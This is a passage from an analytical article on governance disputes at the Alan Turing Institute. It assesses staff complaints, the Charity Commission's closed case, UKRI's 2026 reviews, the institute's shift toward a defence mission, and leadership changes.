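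The two accounts are consistent. In a written parliamentary answer on 16 September 2025, Vallance said UKRI shared the complaint with the whistleblowing team "for them to investigate" and later received "the response to an independent review". So the institute probably chose the reviewer itself. It is also unclear from Vallance's wording whether UKRI saw the review or only the institute's response to it.

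The parliamentary question was about concerns staff raised in December 2024, including the institute's financial transparency and its protection of people who speak up. The UKRI complaint may therefore date from around the time of the no-confidence letter, unless the questioner confused the complaint with the letter.

UKRI reasonably cited the institute's independence, since a funder doesn't employ the staff of the charities it funds. But that independence had not stopped UKRI's auditors from examining the institute's finances in 2023 to check how it handled public money. Sending the complaint back also partly defeated its purpose, because people who complain to an outside body out of fear of their managers want someone other than their employer to investigate.

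Ministers were inconsistent about the institute's independence too. In May 2025 Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, asked what oversight the government had of its governance. Vallance accepted "a clear responsibility for government to ensure that this is run well", according to Hansard. By September he was saying that staff complaints were the institute's responsibility. That month his department defended its influence over the institute's future by citing the institute's heavy reliance on public money, Times Higher Education reported. The same argument would have justified taking an interest in the complaints, especially those about spending.

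### Gurr's unnamed investigator

In October 2025, Gurr went further than the institute had in August, telling the BBC that the unnamed third party had investigated "every single one" of the concerns staff had raised and found no substance in them (*Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*).

It's unclear whether Gurr meant the review of the UKRI complaint or a later one. The UKRI review was finished by 12 August, when the institute was still saying that the Commission had not notified it of any complaint, so that reviewer could have looked at similar allegations but not at the document staff had sent to the Commission. A later review would be better evidence for Gurr's claim, but he didn't mention one in the passages the BBC quoted.

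An employer can commission a fair investigation of itself, but outsiders would usually judge it by who carried it out, what the institute asked them to examine, and whether they interviewed the complainants. Gurr gives none of these details, so his statement is weak evidence that the allegations were false. The complainants' anonymity would also have made the investigation harder, because an investigator can't easily follow up with witnesses who won't identify themselves.

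Gurr sympathised with staff over a "tough" period but did not apologise, and said the institute was now "match fit". The complainants, who still worked there, told the BBC that the institute's reputation was "in tatters" and that the new chapter was "the same words under a new heading". Gurr declared the allegations baseless while the Charity Commission's case was still open.

### The Charity Commission's case

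In August 2025 the Commission said only that it was assessing the concerns "to determine any regulatory role for us". By 5 September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Opening a case meant that the Commission thought the concerns fell within its remit, which does not imply that it thought they were true.

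In March 2026 the Commission issued formal regulatory advice and guidance to the trustees and closed the case without opening a statutory inquiry. It reportedly reminded them of their legal duties. A statutory inquiry can lead the Commission to suspend or remove trustees.

According to its *Case concluding statements*, the Charity Commission publishes a statement on a case short of an inquiry only "exceptionally", for instance when there is significant public interest or a lesson for other charities. Its silence about the details of a case therefore doesn't suggest that it found them trivial.

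The Charity Commission's case on the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, a professional body, ended much as the Turing's did. According to Civil Society's *Case closed at counselling charity after chair and deputy's dismissals*, the Commission was satisfied with the changes the charity had made, gave it advice and guidance, and recommended that it renew its articles of association.

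The Charity Commission was much harsher on the Coventry City of Culture Trust, which went into administration. It opened a compliance case there in February 2023 and eventually criticised the former trustees publicly, calling its findings "serious", according to its *Regulator critical of former trustees at Coventry City of Culture Trust*. The Commission can therefore publicly criticise trustees without holding an inquiry, so its decision not to open one at the Turing doesn't by itself show that it found little wrong.

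Formal advice neither establishes nor rules out that the Turing's trustees broke the law, misused money or presided over a toxic culture. The Commission regulates how trustees carry out their duties, and would not normally decide whether a manager had retaliated against an employee, which is more a matter for an employment tribunal.

The outcome is somewhat at odds with Gurr's claim that none of the concerns had substance. A regulator that found everything in order would have had little reason to give the trustees formal advice about their duties. The advice may have covered something narrower than the complaint, such as how the trustees documented decisions or dealt with whistleblowers, but the regulator probably thought they had something to improve.

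### UKRI's review of April 2026

A week or so later, UKRI published the results of a midterm review of the institute. The panel assessed the institute's focus, performance and contribution as a national institute, and did not investigate the staff's complaints. UKRI reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

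The panel questioned whether the institute had a clear purpose and put its work to good use in the national interest, but it viewed the research more favourably. UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), makes this sound like a verdict on the whole institute.

Some of the five main recommendations are close to what staff had been saying:

| Recommendation | Comparison with staff complaints |
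|---|---|
| A single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core | Conflicts with staff who thought one focus too narrow |
| Stronger governance and more transparent priorities | Close to complaints in both December 2024 and August 2025 |
| Outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which the institute had dropped | Not a prominent staff demand, but a check on how leaders choose projects |
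| Better engagement with key stakeholders, including representation on the board | Unclear, because UKRI does not say which stakeholders |
| A value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC | Close to the allegation of spending without measurable outcomes |

Governance is the point of agreement that most helps the staff's case. EPSRC's earlier panel had mostly criticised the old constitution, but the 2026 panel reviewed the institute under the new rules and still wanted better governance. EPSRC had also demanded a clearer strategy and a plan with milestones two years earlier. Either the institute had not done this well enough, or its funder now wanted something different.

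In 2024 the reviewers endorsed all three of the institute's challenges, but in 2026 they wanted one mission built around security. Government policy had changed in between, with Kyle's letter of July 2025, and UKRI is a government funding body. The panel may have had good reasons of its own for choosing defence, but its recommendation isn't fully independent support for Kyle's view.

The panel's value-for-money finding makes it more believable that leaders could not show what some spending had achieved. It does not establish that anyone spent money improperly, since a project can be poor value because it duplicates work elsewhere or because nobody uses the results.

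None of the five recommendations is about retaliation, workplace culture or the shortage of women in senior posts. These were among the main things staff had protested about since 2024, and UKRI's published conclusions do not resolve them.

### Would defence crowd out everything else?

Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, was the most prominent critic of the new mission. He accepted some defence work but told Times Higher Education that making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute was "a perversion" of its original purpose. He wanted the Turing to give the government "dispassionate advice" on regulation and the ethical use of AI, and doubted that this role would be easy to rebuild once lost.

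Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told Times Higher Education that the shift could exclude many researchers from the institute's work, and that people might stop seeing it as *the* national institute for data science and AI. This risk is serious because reviewers had already criticised the institute in 2024 for serving its founding universities better than the rest of the country.

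Clement-Jones exaggerated how far the institute had moved by September 2025. In October, Gurr told the BBC that work on the environment, sustainability and health would continue. He also admitted that the institute's defence work was "not exclusive" to it, since other public bodies and companies do similar things. This was awkward because the institute was closing projects to concentrate on what only it could do.

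The mission UKRI recommended in 2026 was closer to what Clement-Jones feared, but "resilience" is a broad word. In a May 2026 recruitment notice, the Alan Turing Institute said it worked on national resilience "across defence, national security, climate", and on protecting critical infrastructure. Five of the six research vacancies listed with the notice were in its environment directorate. In October the institute was advertising for a scientist in its fundamental research directorate to lead work on "sovereign" language models.

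Environmental research seems to have survived by becoming part of national resilience work. It's harder to see how advice on AI ethics would do the same. Clement-Jones's objection is stronger as a complaint about losing that advice than as a prediction that the institute would work only on defence.

### "Positive progress"

UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and "critical success factors", the results by which others could judge it. UKRI would help develop the plan, and an independent reviewer would then assess it. Charlotte Deane, the UKRI official responsible for AI, warned that UKRI was prepared to make "difficult changes".

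On 30 November Times Higher Education reported that a midterm review, which it also called an academic review, had found that the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money and was on the right trajectory. Judging by the timing, this was probably the assessment that UKRI had promised. The name is confusing because UKRI had also called its April exercise a midterm review.

The finding of "progress" is encouraging for the institute, but modest. An institute can be making progress and still be poor value, so the two verdicts of 2026 don't contradict each other. The weight of the finding depends largely on what the reviewers counted as progress. Lower costs, or research that public bodies were already using, would be better evidence than a convincing plan, because reviewers had also supported the institute's plans in 2024 and a later panel was dissatisfied with what followed.

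Ministers had made a similar judgement a year earlier, citing little evidence. In September 2025 a parliamentarian asked how the institute was performing against the terms of its £100m grant, including its delivery plans and performance indicators. Vallance replied, without giving figures, that the institute had "made progress with its recent reforms" but needed to go further, according to UK Parliament.

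### Who left, and why

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, around the time the Charity Commission opened its case. She said it was "the right time for new leadership" because the new strategy and the organisational transformation were nearing completion.

It's reasonable to suspect that pressure played a part in Innes's departure. Kyle had asked in July for an executive team with a relevant background, and staff had been demanding new leaders since the previous December. But neither Innes nor the board gave pressure as the reason, and ministers could not have dismissed her because, as Chalmers pointed out in UnHerd (2025), they choose neither the chief executive nor the chair. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the technology department in that month's reshuffle.

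Innes's departure did not satisfy her critics among the staff, who wanted changes to both the board and the executive team. They were unlikely to welcome the appointment of Girolami, the chief scientist and one of the recipients of the first staff letter, as interim chief executive.

Think Digital Partners reported that by October the board had commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had run the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise it on supporting the government's defence and intelligence ambitions. In February 2026 the institute announced that George Williamson would become its chief executive in May. He was head of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for national security.

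Williamson's background was close to what Kyle had asked for and a good fit for the mission that UKRI recommended in April. The board chose him before UKRI published its review, so the appointment can't have been a response to the published recommendations, though the board may well have known what its funder wanted.

The institute announced on 1 April 2026 that Gurr was stepping down to become permanent chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that his term there would last five years.

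His new job suggests that ministers didn't hold the complaints against him, because the government appoints the authority's chair and it would be odd to give a five-year public post to someone they were forcing out over a failure of governance. It doesn't show whether the complaints were justified. The timing still looks suspicious, because the Commission had closed its case only days before and UKRI was about to publish its review. In his October interview he had said that he loved his job at the Turing, and he gave no sign that he would consider leaving if the Commission found problems.

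Vanessa Lawrence, who had been co-deputy chair, took over from Gurr in the interim. The two most senior people had now gone, as the complainants wanted, but the first replacement for each came from the leadership they had complained about.

Wider changes came more slowly. In May 2026 the institute began recruiting at least two new trustees, particularly people with experience in finance, audit and risk, human resources or executive pay. These skills were sensible choices because staff had accused the board of poor oversight of spending and culture, though the institute may simply have been replacing trustees whose terms were ending. It said the board would be "building stakeholder confidence" and laying new foundations for governance. In September, 16 months after Jonathan Starck left, the institute was also advertising for a chief technology officer (Alan Turing Institute, *Chief Technology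 Officer*).
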